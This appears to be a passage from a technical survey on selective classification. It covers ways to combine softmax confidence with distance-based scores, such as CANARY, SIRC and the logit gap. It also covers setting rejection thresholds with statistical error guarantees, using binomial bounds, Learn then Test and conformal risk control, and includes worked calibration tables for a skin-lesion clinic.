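Suppose a network classifies 800 photographs with high confidence (a high softmax score) and a 2% error rate, and 200 with low confidence and a 20% error rate. Photographs far from the training data make up 10% of the high-confidence group and 60% of the low-confidence group. Within each group, the error rate is the same for distant and close photographs. Overall, the network is wrong on 12.8% of the distant photographs and 3.8% of the close ones, because more of the distant ones have low confidence. Distance therefore predicts errors on its own, but it adds nothing for a user who already knows the softmax score.

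If 12 of the 16 errors among the confident predictions are on the 80 distant photographs, rejecting those 80 lowers the error rate from 2% to 0.6%. No softmax threshold could do this if the distant photographs have the same confidence as the others.

*ShiftGuard* found the unhelpful case. When it combined distance with softmax confidence and entropy, the result detected errors less well than confidence alone. The potential benefit is greater when some inputs are novel. If an input has a probability $q$ of being novel, and the network is always wrong on novel inputs and wrong with probability $r$ on familiar ones, then

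$$P(\text{error}) = q + (1-q)\,r.$$

A softmax value of 98% suggests an error probability of 2%, but a 10% chance that the input is novel raises it to 11.8%.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived the best rule for a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. The system should reject an input when

$$r(x) + w\,g(x) > \lambda, \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}.$$

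The weight $w$ grows with the penalty for accepting a novel input, and λ is the threshold. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also bases its optimal rule on the top-class probability and a ratio of densities. But $g(x)$ depends on novel inputs that the user has not seen. Franc and colleagues proved that no method can reliably learn the best rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the novel data. Their method also uses unlabelled inputs recorded in deployment. A user who substitutes a distance score for $g(x)$ assumes that novel inputs lie far from the training data.

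### CANARY step by step

CANARY, which Shin and Kim propose in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combines softmax confidence with distance. It needs the training data but does not change the network.

1. Run the network on the training images and keep those it classifies correctly. Find the 512 directions in which their embeddings vary most, known as principal components, and remove them from every embedding. With these directions as the columns of $V$ and the mean embedding μ, an embedding $h$ becomes the residual $u = (I - VV^T)(h-\mu)$. For ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer with 768-dimensional embeddings, 256 dimensions remain.
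2. For a new input, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles, using validation images that the network classifies correctly. The distance percentile $s_d$ is the share of these images with a larger distance. The confidence percentile $s_m$ is the share with the same or lower confidence.
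4. Add the weighted logarithms:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_d$$

Suppose there are 1,000 correctly classified validation photographs. The network's confidence on a new photograph is at least as high as on 600 of them, and only 20 of them have a larger distance, so $s_m$ is 0.60 and $s_d$ is 0.02. With $w = 0.8$, the score is 0.8 × (−0.511) + 0.2 × (−3.912) = −1.19. On a second photograph, the network's confidence is lower, with $s_m = 0.40$, but the distance is ordinary, with $s_d = 0.70$. Its score is −0.80, so it ranks higher. With $w = 0.95$, the scores are −0.68 and −0.89, so the first photograph ranks higher. The combined score is not a probability, so the user still has to set its threshold on a calibration set.

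The logarithm gives a very low percentile a large effect. In the formula as printed, an input farther away than every validation image gets a percentile of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Adding 1 to both the count and the total, as in the percentile formula for distance scores, avoids this.

Shin and Kim chose $w$ on one half of the ordinary validation images, checked it on the other half, and averaged over five random splits. The weights for the ImageNet networks ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so softmax confidence always received more weight than distance.

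### What softmax already contains

Shin and Kim ran a factorial experiment to find out which part of a distance score adds information. They tested combinations of three design choices: the method for removing the main directions, the distance measure, and whether to compare an input with the whole training set or only with its predicted class. On ViT-B/16, comparing only with the predicted class raised the AUROC of the distance score alone by 5.6 percentage points. The method for removing directions made a difference of 2.1 points, and the distance measure made a difference of 1.5 points.

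Combining distance with softmax confidence reduced the advantage of measuring distance to the predicted class, rather than to the whole training set, to about 0.2 points on every network. An input far from its predicted class is often close to another class, and its softmax confidence is then already low. The choice still mattered on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. Adding distance to the predicted class improved on softmax alone for every network, while adding distance to the whole training set made results worse for ViT-B/16.

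The evidence for removing the main directions is weaker. Shin and Kim argue that distance adds information only in the directions that remain. But on Swin-B, another transformer, removing 512 directions instead of none changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.1 points, while CANARY's gain over softmax on that network was 0.8 points. The clearest benefit of removing directions is that it reduces the size of the stored reference data.

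### Gains on changed images

The main test ran five ImageNet networks on 77 changed versions of the test data, giving 385 combinations. Seventy-five versions applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions). CANARY matched or improved on the softmax score's e-AURC in 382 combinations and its AUROC in 379. The largest loss in AUROC was 0.02 percentage points.

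The size of the gain depended on how well softmax already ranked predictions. Since both scores rank the same predictions, the difference in e-AURC equals the average reduction in selective error across all coverage levels.

| Network | Softmax AUROC, ordinary images | Weight on softmax | Softmax AUROC, changed images | CANARY AUROC, changed images | Average fall in selective error (percentage points) |
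|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8% | 0.95 | 85.4% | 85.5% | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.6% | 0.95 | 83.9% | 84.0% | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.1% | 0.80 | 85.3% | 85.8% | 0.45 |
| Swin-B | 86.1% | 0.80 | 83.0% | 83.8% | 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 83.2% | 84.1% | 0.95 |

For ViT-B/16, the improvement of 0.08 points of AUROC is too small to matter in practice. The largest gain was on ImageNet-R with EfficientNet-B4, where the AUROC rose from 81.3% to 84.1%. A second version of ViT-B/16, fine-tuned differently, gained 0.42 points. It classified slightly more images correctly than the first version but had a worse softmax ranking. A user can therefore estimate the likely benefit better from the softmax AUROC on ordinary labelled cases than from the network's accuracy.

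The count of 382 out of 385 overstates the strength of the evidence. All but 10 of the combinations use corrupted copies of the same ImageNet validation photographs, so they are far from independent, and many of the improvements are tiny. The changed images all belong to classes the networks know, so the results don't show how well CANARY rejects images that belong to none of them. On CIFAR-100, CANARY matched or beat softmax on AUROC in 136 of 150 combinations, but another distance-based method had a higher average AUROC on both networks. CANARY also cannot catch a mistake on an input that looks typical of the wrong class, such as an early melanoma that looks just like a mole.

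### Requiring both scores to pass

A simpler rule accepts a prediction only if its confidence and its distance each pass a separate threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) chooses the pair of thresholds with a measure called DS-F1, which rewards accepting correct predictions on familiar inputs and penalises accepting mistakes or novel inputs. Computing DS-F1 therefore requires examples of novel inputs. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) converts several distance-like scores to percentiles and rejects an input if the smallest percentile is too low, which is the same as requiring every score to pass.

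Each added threshold rejects more correct predictions. If the confidence and distance thresholds each reject 5% of correct predictions independently, together they reject 9.75%. Setting each to reject 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%. Choosing from 20 candidate thresholds for each score also means comparing 400 pairs, so certifying an error limit requires a larger correction for multiple comparisons.

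This rule works well when some inputs should never get an automatic answer. With a 2.5% cut-off, it would reject the photograph with a distance percentile of 0.02 however confident the network was. Rejection is right if the photograph shows a shoe, but wasteful if it merely came from a new camera whose images the network handles well. The rule also accepts inputs that barely pass both thresholds, even though two weak warnings together may mean a high chance of error.

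### SIRC

The Softmax Information Retaining Combination, or SIRC, lets a second score matter mainly when it is unusually low. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as

$$C = -(1 - s_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(s_2-a)}\right),$$

where $s_1$ is the maximum softmax probability and $s_2$ is a score that tends to be lower for novel inputs. They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the mean of $s_2$ on familiar data and $b$ to 1 divided by the standard deviation, so SIRC needs no novel examples.

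For a softmax value of 0.95, the first factor is −0.05. The second factor is 1.05 when $s_2$ is at its mean, which hardly changes the score. The second factor rises to 2 when $s_2$ is three standard deviations below the mean. At six standard deviations below, it reaches 21, which moves the input far down the ranking.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with a residual score, which measures how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training data. On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, they set thresholds that accepted 95% of correct predictions. The average share of novel images accepted fell from 43.3% with softmax alone to 35.0% with SIRC. Across three network types, SIRC lowered the AUROC for detecting ordinary mistakes by less than 0.2 points. On colonoscopy images, the residual score was worse than chance, but SIRC accepted only slightly more of them than softmax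 alone (27.3% versus 26.5%).

Later comparisons were less favourable. In the CANARY tests, SIRC with a residual score matched or beat softmax on e-AURC in 289 of 385 combinations, and its largest loss was 3.9 points of AUROC. Those tests measured mistakes on known classes, while SIRC is mainly meant to reject novel ones.

Multiplying softmax confidence directly by a distance percentile is much riskier. When Shin and Kim tried this with another distance-like score, AUROC fell by 5.6 to 10.6 points on all four networks tested. Softmax values for most correct predictions are close to 1, while their distance percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the product depends mostly on distance.

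### The likelihood-ratio argument for adding scores

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the network classifies correctly and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. Among rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, the rule that rejects the inputs with the lowest $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ accepts the fewest errors. This ratio is proportional to the odds of a correct prediction, so ranking inputs by it is equivalent to ranking them by the error probability in Chow's rule.

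Heng and Soh estimate the ratio by comparing an input's distance to correctly classified training examples with its distance to misclassified ones. They add a multiple of the logit gap, which is the largest logit minus the second largest. Adding the logarithms of ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios. If an input's confidence value is 9 times as common among correct predictions as among errors, and the input's distance is one third as common, the combined ratio is 3.

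That multiplication is justified if the two scores are independent within the correct predictions and within the errors. Otherwise it can count the same evidence twice. The theorem behind the sum also requires that both scores be optimal and that the densities have a matching product form. If either score were optimal for the whole input, adding the other could not improve it, so the support for combining them comes from the experiments.

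| Average AURC on ImageNet and changed versions | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.084 | 0.054 |
| Logit gap | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| Best combination with distance | 0.050 | 0.039 |

CLIP matches images with text descriptions, and EVA is a conventional classifier. For both networks, about four fifths of the improvement over softmax came from switching to the logit gap, which needs no distances. A user who has only class probabilities can compute it as $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest. The logit gap is not always better than softmax. On changed Amazon product reviews, its AURC was 0.141, compared with 0.139 for softmax and 0.136 for the best combination.

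The method needs misclassified examples, and a network that fits its training data almost perfectly misclassifies very few of them. Misclassified held-out examples can be used instead, provided the user does not also use them to set the threshold.

### When the extra storage and tuning pay

CANARY needs little memory or computing time. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the reference data take up about 0.6 gigabytes, and scoring adds about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. The requirements that are harder to meet are access to embeddings, enough training images to find a 100th neighbour in every class, and labelled cases for choosing the weight.

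Heng and Soh show that the benefit of adding distance depends on the amount of reference data. For CLIP on ordinary ImageNet images, the logit gap alone had an AURC of 0.0483. Adding nearest-neighbour distances lowered it to 0.0481 with 0.1% of the labelled images (roughly one per class), 0.0458 with 1%, and 0.0398 with all of them. With 1%, the version based on Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 0.105, far worse than the logit gap alone.

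Results on medical texts also vary by task. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, scored methods on a scale from 0 (random ranking) to 1 (perfect ranking). For diagnoses from outpatient visits, softmax scored 0.40, an embedding-based density score 0.17, and their combination 0.47. For predicting deaths from hospital records, the best combinations scored 0.47, below the 0.49 for Monte Carlo dropout alone.

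A user should therefore try the logit gap first. SIRC is an easy next step if novel inputs are the main concern and embeddings are available. CANARY is worth testing when softmax ranks predictions poorly and the training data are available. A gain as small as the one on ViT-B/16 would not be detectable in a pilot sample with 20 errors, so the simpler score is the better choice unless the combined score clearly raises coverage at the error limit. The cases used to choose the weight should be separate from those used to set the threshold.

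## Setting a threshold that keeps errors within a limit

The usual way to set a threshold is to choose the lowest one that keeps the observed error among accepted calibration cases within the limit. This accepts as many cases as possible, but the error on new cases exceeds the limit about half the time.

### Why the shortcut is too optimistic

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) explains why a threshold set where the observed error first reaches 5% is about equally likely to meet or exceed that limit. If the true error rises steadily as the threshold falls, the observed error first reaches 5% near the point where the true error is also 5%, so the true error may be slightly below or above the limit by chance. With 500 accepted cases, the observed rate typically differs from the true one by about 1 percentage point, and with 100 cases by about 2.

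Searching for a threshold adds to the problem. A threshold that accepts 100 calibration cases and has a true error rate of 7% will show five or fewer errors in 29% of calibration sets, and so appear to meet a 5% limit. The more such thresholds a user tries, the more likely one is to pass by chance. The shortcut then selects that threshold because it is lower and so accepts more cases.

Zhou and Wang measured how often this happens. For each setting, they ran 100 trials, each with 200 simulated calibration cases and 5,000 simulated test cases. With a 5% limit, the shortcut broke the limit in 49% of trials when the classifier was wrong on 10% of all cases, in 73% when it was wrong on 30%, and in 70% when it was wrong on half. They also split real data at random, making calibration and test cases exchangeable. The shortcut broke its limit in 20% to 68% of splits for detectors of faulty machine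 sounds and in 34% to 52% for a detector of AI-generated images.

Brom and Weigang found similar results for text models that choose among options the caller describes. The shortcut was harmless only where the model could answer nearly everything and still meet the limit. Elsewhere, it broke the limit in 39% to 53% of calibration draws.

### Correcting for the number of thresholds

The exact binomial bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. If each of $K$ thresholds has a chance δ of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can be as high as $K\delta$. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients* (2025) makes this point about searching over valid bounds, and adds that $K\delta$ is pessimistic because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases.

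The Bonferroni correction covers the worst case by testing each threshold at δ/K. Without any errors, a threshold then needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

accepted cases. Zhou and Wang treated each of their 200 calibration scores as a candidate threshold and set δ to 10%, so each test had a failure probability of 0.05%. Certifying a 5% limit took 149 error-free cases, compared with 45 for a single fixed threshold.

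The required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of $K$. *ShiftGuard* corrected for 315 combinations at a δ of 5%, which raises the requirement for a 5% limit from 59 error-free cases to 171. This correction allows the user to choose any combination that passes, and *ShiftGuard* chose the one that accepted the most calibration images.

Another way to avoid the correction is to split the labelled cases. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes choosing a threshold on development data, then testing only that threshold on calibration data with the full δ. The search on the development data can use any method, including the shortcut. But a threshold whose error on the development data is right at the limit will probably fail the calibration test, so it is safer to choose one whose error there is well below the limit.

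Brom and Weigang also tested a rule without the correction. It checks every threshold with a bound close to the exact one and keeps the lowest threshold that passes. In their main comparison, it broke the limit in at most 3.7% of draws, within the intended 5%. Most of the shortcut's failures therefore came from omitting the bound rather than the correction. The uncorrected rule still has no guarantee, and the oncology study found that uncorrected bounds did not reliably keep errors within the study's limit.

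### Hoeffding's bound, the exact bound and the betting bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper bound on the error rate. For an observed error $\hat e$ among $m$ accepted cases, it is

$$U = \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1 and allows for the largest possible variance, which for right-or-wrong labels occurs at an error rate of 50%. At an error rate of 5%, the variance is less than a fifth of that. In the audit by Zhou and Wang, certifying a 5% limit with this inequality would take about 1,520 error-free cases instead of 149. Certifying a 10% limit would take about 380, so 200 calibration cases would not be enough even for a perfect detector.

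The betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tests a candidate error rate $R$ with an imaginary game. A gambler who thinks the true error is below $R$ starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the accepted cases in random order. Each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1 - \nu(x - R),$$

where $x$ is the loss, 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The stake ν may depend only on earlier cases. If the true error is $R$ or higher, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The upper bound is the lowest $R$ at which the wealth does reach it.

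With a stake of 1 and $R$ at 5%, a correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and an error multiplies it by 0.05. In the audit's setting, the wealth must reach 2,000, which takes 156 correct predictions in a row, close to the 149 that the exact bound requires.

A user needs the betting bound when losses can take values other than 0 and 1. For example, if a missed melanoma has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.1, the limit applies to the average loss among accepted cases, and the exact binomial bound is no longer valid. Hoeffding's bound would also be valid but looser.

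For right-or-wrong labels, the exact bound is the better default. In a simulation with a true error of 10% and 200 cases, Zhou and Wang obtained an average upper bound of 14.3% with the exact method, 15.6% with betting and 18.7% with Hoeffding's inequality. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, reports that betting gave a lower bound than the exact method on four collections of text queries. The gap between the two methods is small in both studies, and the exact bound can be calculated with one spreadsheet formula.

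The choice of bound strongly affected coverage in the audit. The table shows the simulations in which the classifier was wrong on 10% of all cases.

| Rule | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0% | 0% | 76.2% |
| Exact binomial | 0.8% | 54.5% | 98.7% |
| Betting | 0.8% | 49.4% | 96.9% |
| Shortcut | 84.7% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Trials in which the shortcut broke the limit | 49% | 9% | 0% |

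None of the three bounds broke the limit in these simulations. At the 5% limit this is weak evidence for them, because they accepted almost no cases. The result at 10% is more informative, because the exact bound accepted over half the cases. But it still rejected many more than the shortcut, which accepted nearly all of them and broke the limit in only 9% of trials.

A tight bound cannot make up for a score that barely separates errors from correct answers. The machine-sound detectors had such scores, and the thresholds set with each of the three bounds accepted almost no inputs at error limits up to 20%.

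### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm that many later papers still use, among them *When should we trust the annotation?* It searches by repeated halving:

1. Sort the $m$ calibration cases by score and take the score in the middle as the threshold.
2. Compute the exact upper bound on the selective error, with δ divided by the number of steps, $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$.
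3. If the bound is below the limit, move halfway towards lower thresholds. Otherwise move halfway towards higher ones.
4. Repeat until the steps run out, and return the last threshold with its bound.

With 5,000 calibration cases the search takes 13 steps, so it divides δ by 13 instead of 5,000.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 93.5% of the images correctly. They used about 5,000 images for calibration and as many for testing, and set δ to 0.1%. The last column of the table applies their formula to the calibration results they report.

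| Error limit | Test error | Test coverage | Published bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% | 4.91% | 5.8% |

The test errors all met the limits, but the published bounds are too low for the stated confidence. For the 1% limit, the network made about 31 errors on 3,911 accepted calibration images. Even without dividing δ by 13, the exact bound on the error rate is 1.3%. A softmax threshold can therefore reduce this network's error to about 1% at 79% coverage, but the experiment does not establish with 99.9% confidence that the 1% limit held.

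The correction for 13 steps also needs checking, because the published proof treats the 13 thresholds as fixed. The search instead chooses each threshold according to whether the previous one passed, which depends on the labels. Across all possible outcomes, it could reach thousands of thresholds.

Dividing by the number of steps is still enough if the user fixes the candidate thresholds in advance and the true selective error never rises as the threshold rises. If a threshold that truly meets the limit fails its test, the search moves only to higher thresholds. These also meet the limit, so the search can no longer pass a threshold whose true error is above it. The search can therefore pass such a threshold for the first time only if every earlier test gave the right result. Right results at every step determine a single path of at most 13 thresholds, whatever the labels turn out to be,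 and the correction covers all of them.

Real scores can violate the second condition. If a network is confidently wrong on one unusual group of photographs, the selective error may rise at the highest thresholds. A cautious user can divide δ by the number of all candidates instead. For a 1% limit, a δ of 0.1% and 5,000 candidates, this raises the requirement from 943 error-free cases to 1,535. Despite the weakness in the proof, the algorithm has not broken the limit more often than δ allows in experiments so far. Brom and Weigang set δ to 5%, and the algorithm broke the limit in at most 0.4% of draws.

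A more practical flaw is that the algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, even if that threshold failed. The user should keep the lowest threshold that passed, and reject everything if none did.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the true selective error exceeds α. If $k$ of $m$ accepted calibration cases are wrong, the p-value is the probability of $k$ errors or fewer at an error rate of exactly α:

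$$p = P(\text{Binomial}(m, \alpha) \le k).$$

A threshold passes if $p \le \delta$, or equivalently if the exact upper bound is at most α. The user can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ among the tests, but fixed-sequence testing lets the user test each threshold at the full δ. The user orders the thresholds before seeing any labels, usually from highest to lowest, tests them in that order until one fails, and uses the last one that passed.

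The stopping rule makes a correction unnecessary. The procedure can return a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold in the fixed order passes its test, and the chance of this is at most δ. This holds even if the true error rises and falls along the sequence. In the audit's setting, a threshold with no errors would need 45 accepted cases instead of 149.

The rule is easy to implement incorrectly. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its software searched the whole grid instead of stopping at the first failure, and that the results had to be corrected.

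Basu reports that, on commands to a voice assistant with a 10% limit and Hoeffding's bound, switching from the Bonferroni correction to fixed-sequence testing raised coverage from 73.8% to 94.0%. However, Basu's limit applies to the share of all inputs that are both accepted and misclassified, so at 50% coverage, a 10% limit permits a selective error of 20%.

A fixed sequence is weakest at its start, because the highest thresholds accept so few cases that a single confident mistake, or the small number of cases alone, can end the procedure. *ThinkJev* (2026) used Learn then Test to decide which decisions a system's first stage could answer by itself. With one language model and a 5% limit, the first stage answered 24.5% of test decisions with an error rate of 3.9%. With a 1% limit, none of the three models from the same family could answer any of the decisions.

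Brom and Weigang compared the methods on 2,000 labelled requests, which they treated as the whole population. They drew 1,000 calibration cases from this population 10,000 times. Each cell below gives the share of draws in which errors exceeded the limit, followed by the average coverage. Jev is a commercial model, and the other two are versions of Laya, a model with public weights.

| Model and error limit | Shortcut | Learn then Test | Selection with Guaranteed Risk |
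|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, 1% | 48.7%, 88.0% | 1.7%, 44.7% | 0.4%, 12.8% |
| Laya typed-decisions, 5% | 49.1%, 86.8% | 3.2%, 81.1% | 0.3%, 79.3% |
| Laya English, 5% | 49.7%, 83.1% | 2.3%, 47.1% | 0.3%, 69.4% |

Learn then Test usually accepted more predictions than Selection with Guaranteed Risk, but not on Laya English, where its sequence of tests often stopped early. Selection with Guaranteed Risk uses a halving search that starts in the middle of the ranking, so it can still work when a few of the top-ranked predictions are wrong.

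A user can reduce the risk of stopping early by starting the sequence at a threshold expected to accept a few hundred cases, based on a pilot sample or unlabelled inputs collected beforehand. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ divided equally among them. Five or ten thresholds are usually enough, since two thresholds that differ by a few cases are hardly worth testing separately.

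### Why 95% label coverage does not mean 95% accuracy

Split conformal prediction, the most common way to build label sets with a chosen label coverage, needs only a calibration set:

1. For each of $n$ calibration cases, compute 1 minus the softmax value of the true label.
2. Sort these numbers and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, called $q$. With 999 cases and α at 5%, this is the 950th smallest.
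3. For a new input, return every label with a softmax value of at least $1-q$.

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its true label is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. The prediction set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 95%, averaged over calibration sets and new cases.

Suppose $q$ is 0.80 for the skin-lesion classifier, so the set includes every label with a softmax value of at least 20%. When the top value is above 80%, the set contains one label. Otherwise it contains both "benign" and "malignant". Out of 1,000 new photographs, 600 might get one label and 400 both. At 95% label coverage, 50 sets leave out the true label. A set with both labels always includes the true one, so all 50 errors are among the 600 single-label sets, which have an error rate of 8.3%.

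A user who accepts only single-label sets is in effect using a softmax threshold of 0.80. The conformal procedure sets this threshold without using the error rate among accepted cases. The user can keep the threshold if it passes the exact binomial test on separate cases.

With more than two classes, larger sets can also miss the true label, and a set can be empty, so the error rate among single-label sets may be above or below 5%. Sets suit a doctor who wants a short list of possible diagnoses, but not a system that acts on one label. Basu found that conformal sets for voice commands contained 1.67 labels on average at 90% label coverage, and an assistant given more than one label still has to choose which command to carry out.

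Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) combine the two ideas in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*. Their system first rejects low-confidence inputs, then builds label sets for the rest. Choosing the cut-off from the calibration cases alone would break exchangeability between accepted calibration cases and an accepted new case, so one version recomputes the cut-off with each new input included. Another version reuses the calibration thresholds, which is faster but slightly more conservative. Both control how often the sets fail among accepted inputs, though a set may still contain several labels.

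### Conformal risk control for accepted predictions

Conformal risk control extends the conformal idea from missing labels to other losses between 0 and 1. It picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{1 + \text{sum of the } n \text{ calibration losses}}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. The guarantee requires that no case's loss rises as the threshold rises. The share of all inputs that are accepted and wrong meets this condition. Selective error, the error rate among accepted inputs, does not, because rejecting a correct prediction leaves the same number of errors among fewer accepted inputs and can raise the rate.

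Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, handles selective error by giving each case a loss of 1 if the system accepts a wrong prediction, 0 if it accepts a correct one and α if it rejects. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective error is at most α. Raising the threshold can increase a case's loss from 0 to α, so the ordinary guarantee fails. The replacement guarantee depends on stability, meaning how little the result changes when one calibration case is left out. The average loss can exceed α by at most a stability term β, and running the procedure at a lower limit offsets this excess.

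On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with the uncorrected procedure and slightly above it with the corrected one. Learn then Test was stricter, and its coverage varied more.

Two points weaken this guarantee. Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration cases and has no proof that the estimate is reliable. The published result also leaves out the conversion from average loss to selective error, which divides the excess β by coverage. At 50% coverage, an excess of 0.006 in the average loss becomes 1.2 percentage points in the selective error.

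A larger difference from Learn then Test is that conformal risk control limits only the average over calibration sets, as the guarantee of label coverage does. If half of all calibration sets gave a selective error of 3% and the other half 7%, with equal coverage, the average would be 5% and the guarantee would hold. Learn then Test would allow the 7% outcome with probability at most δ, so it is the better choice for anyone who has to vouch for one system.

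Two other papers extend conformal risk control. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses the same kind of loss, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, and it recommends checking smaller sets with repeated random splits. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) covers losses that vary by degree, such as the squared error of a predicted health outcome.

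Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, set a minimum coverage as well as an error limit, since a system can meet any error limit by accepting almost nothing. Like Learn then Test, their procedure gives a high-probability guarantee, which also includes a lower bound on the system's net benefit. If no candidate meets both requirements, the procedure reports that the task is infeasible. Compared with a simpler method based on Hoeffding's inequality, it certified up to 22 percentage points more coverage on one image-segmentation dataset but no more on another.

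### A calibration table worked to a threshold

Suppose the clinic labels 1,000 photographs and sets both the error limit and the failure probability to 5%. Before looking at the labels, it fixes five softmax thresholds. The last two columns give the exact upper bound at δ = 5% and at the Bonferroni-corrected δ = 1%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error | Upper bound, δ = 5% | Upper bound, δ = 1% |
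|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.90 | 650 | 22 | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 39 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 63 | 7.0% | 8.6% | 9.2% |

The shortcut would give a threshold of 0.80, where the observed error is just below 5% but the true error could plausibly be 6%. The Bonferroni correction allows 0.95. Learn then Test starts at 0.99 and uses the bounds for a δ of 5%. The first three thresholds pass and 0.80 fails, so the clinic sets the threshold at 0.90 and accepts about 65% of photographs. The clinic must choose between the two corrections before seeing the table, because picking the one with higher coverage afterward would be another search over the same data.

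Now suppose the clinic had labelled only 200 photographs, with nearly the same error rates:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error | Upper bound, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| 0.90 | 130 | 4 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.80 | 160 | 8 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.70 | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 11.2% |

Every bound is above 5%, so no threshold qualifies and the clinic should send all photographs to review for now. The shortcut would again have given a threshold of 0.80.

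The clinic needs more labelled photographs and can estimate how many. Suppose it tests only the threshold 0.95, which accepts half of the photographs and has a true error of 2.4%. The threshold has about a 60% chance of passing with 420 labelled photographs and about a 90% chance with 1,000. If the clinic wants to test at both 420 and 1,000, it should plan both tests in advance and give each a δ of 2.5%, because a second test gives a threshold that exceeds the error limit another chance to pass by luck.

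## Setting separate thresholds for classes and groups

A single threshold can meet an overall error limit and still reject nearly every case of a hard class. Suppose the clinic's network sorts photographs into moles, warts and melanomas, and a single softmax threshold of 0.90 gives these results on 1,000 photographs:

| True class | Photographs | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Error |
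|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 700 | 630 | 6 | 90% | 1.0% |
| Wart | 250 | 200 | 6 | 80% | 3.0% |
| Melanoma | 50 | 4 | 2 | 8% | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 834 | 14 | 83.4% | 1.7% |

The overall error of 1.7% is far below a 5% limit, but the system rejects 46 of the 50 melanomas and mislabels two of the four it accepts.

*SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in sleep medicine, where networks assign 30-second recordings to sleep stages. One stage, N1, is hard to recognise but matters to doctors. When only the overall error was limited, to 5%, it was 4.8% on one sleep dataset and 4.5% on another, but the error for N1 was extremely high.

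### Predicted class and true class

When a new photograph arrives, the system has the network's predicted class but not the true class. It can therefore apply one threshold to "mole" predictions and another to "melanoma" predictions. These thresholds are suitable for limiting prediction-conditional error. The user groups the accepted calibration cases by predicted class and applies the exact binomial bound to each group. If three classes share a failure probability of 5% equally, a 5% error limit requires 80 error-free accepted predictions per class instead of 59.

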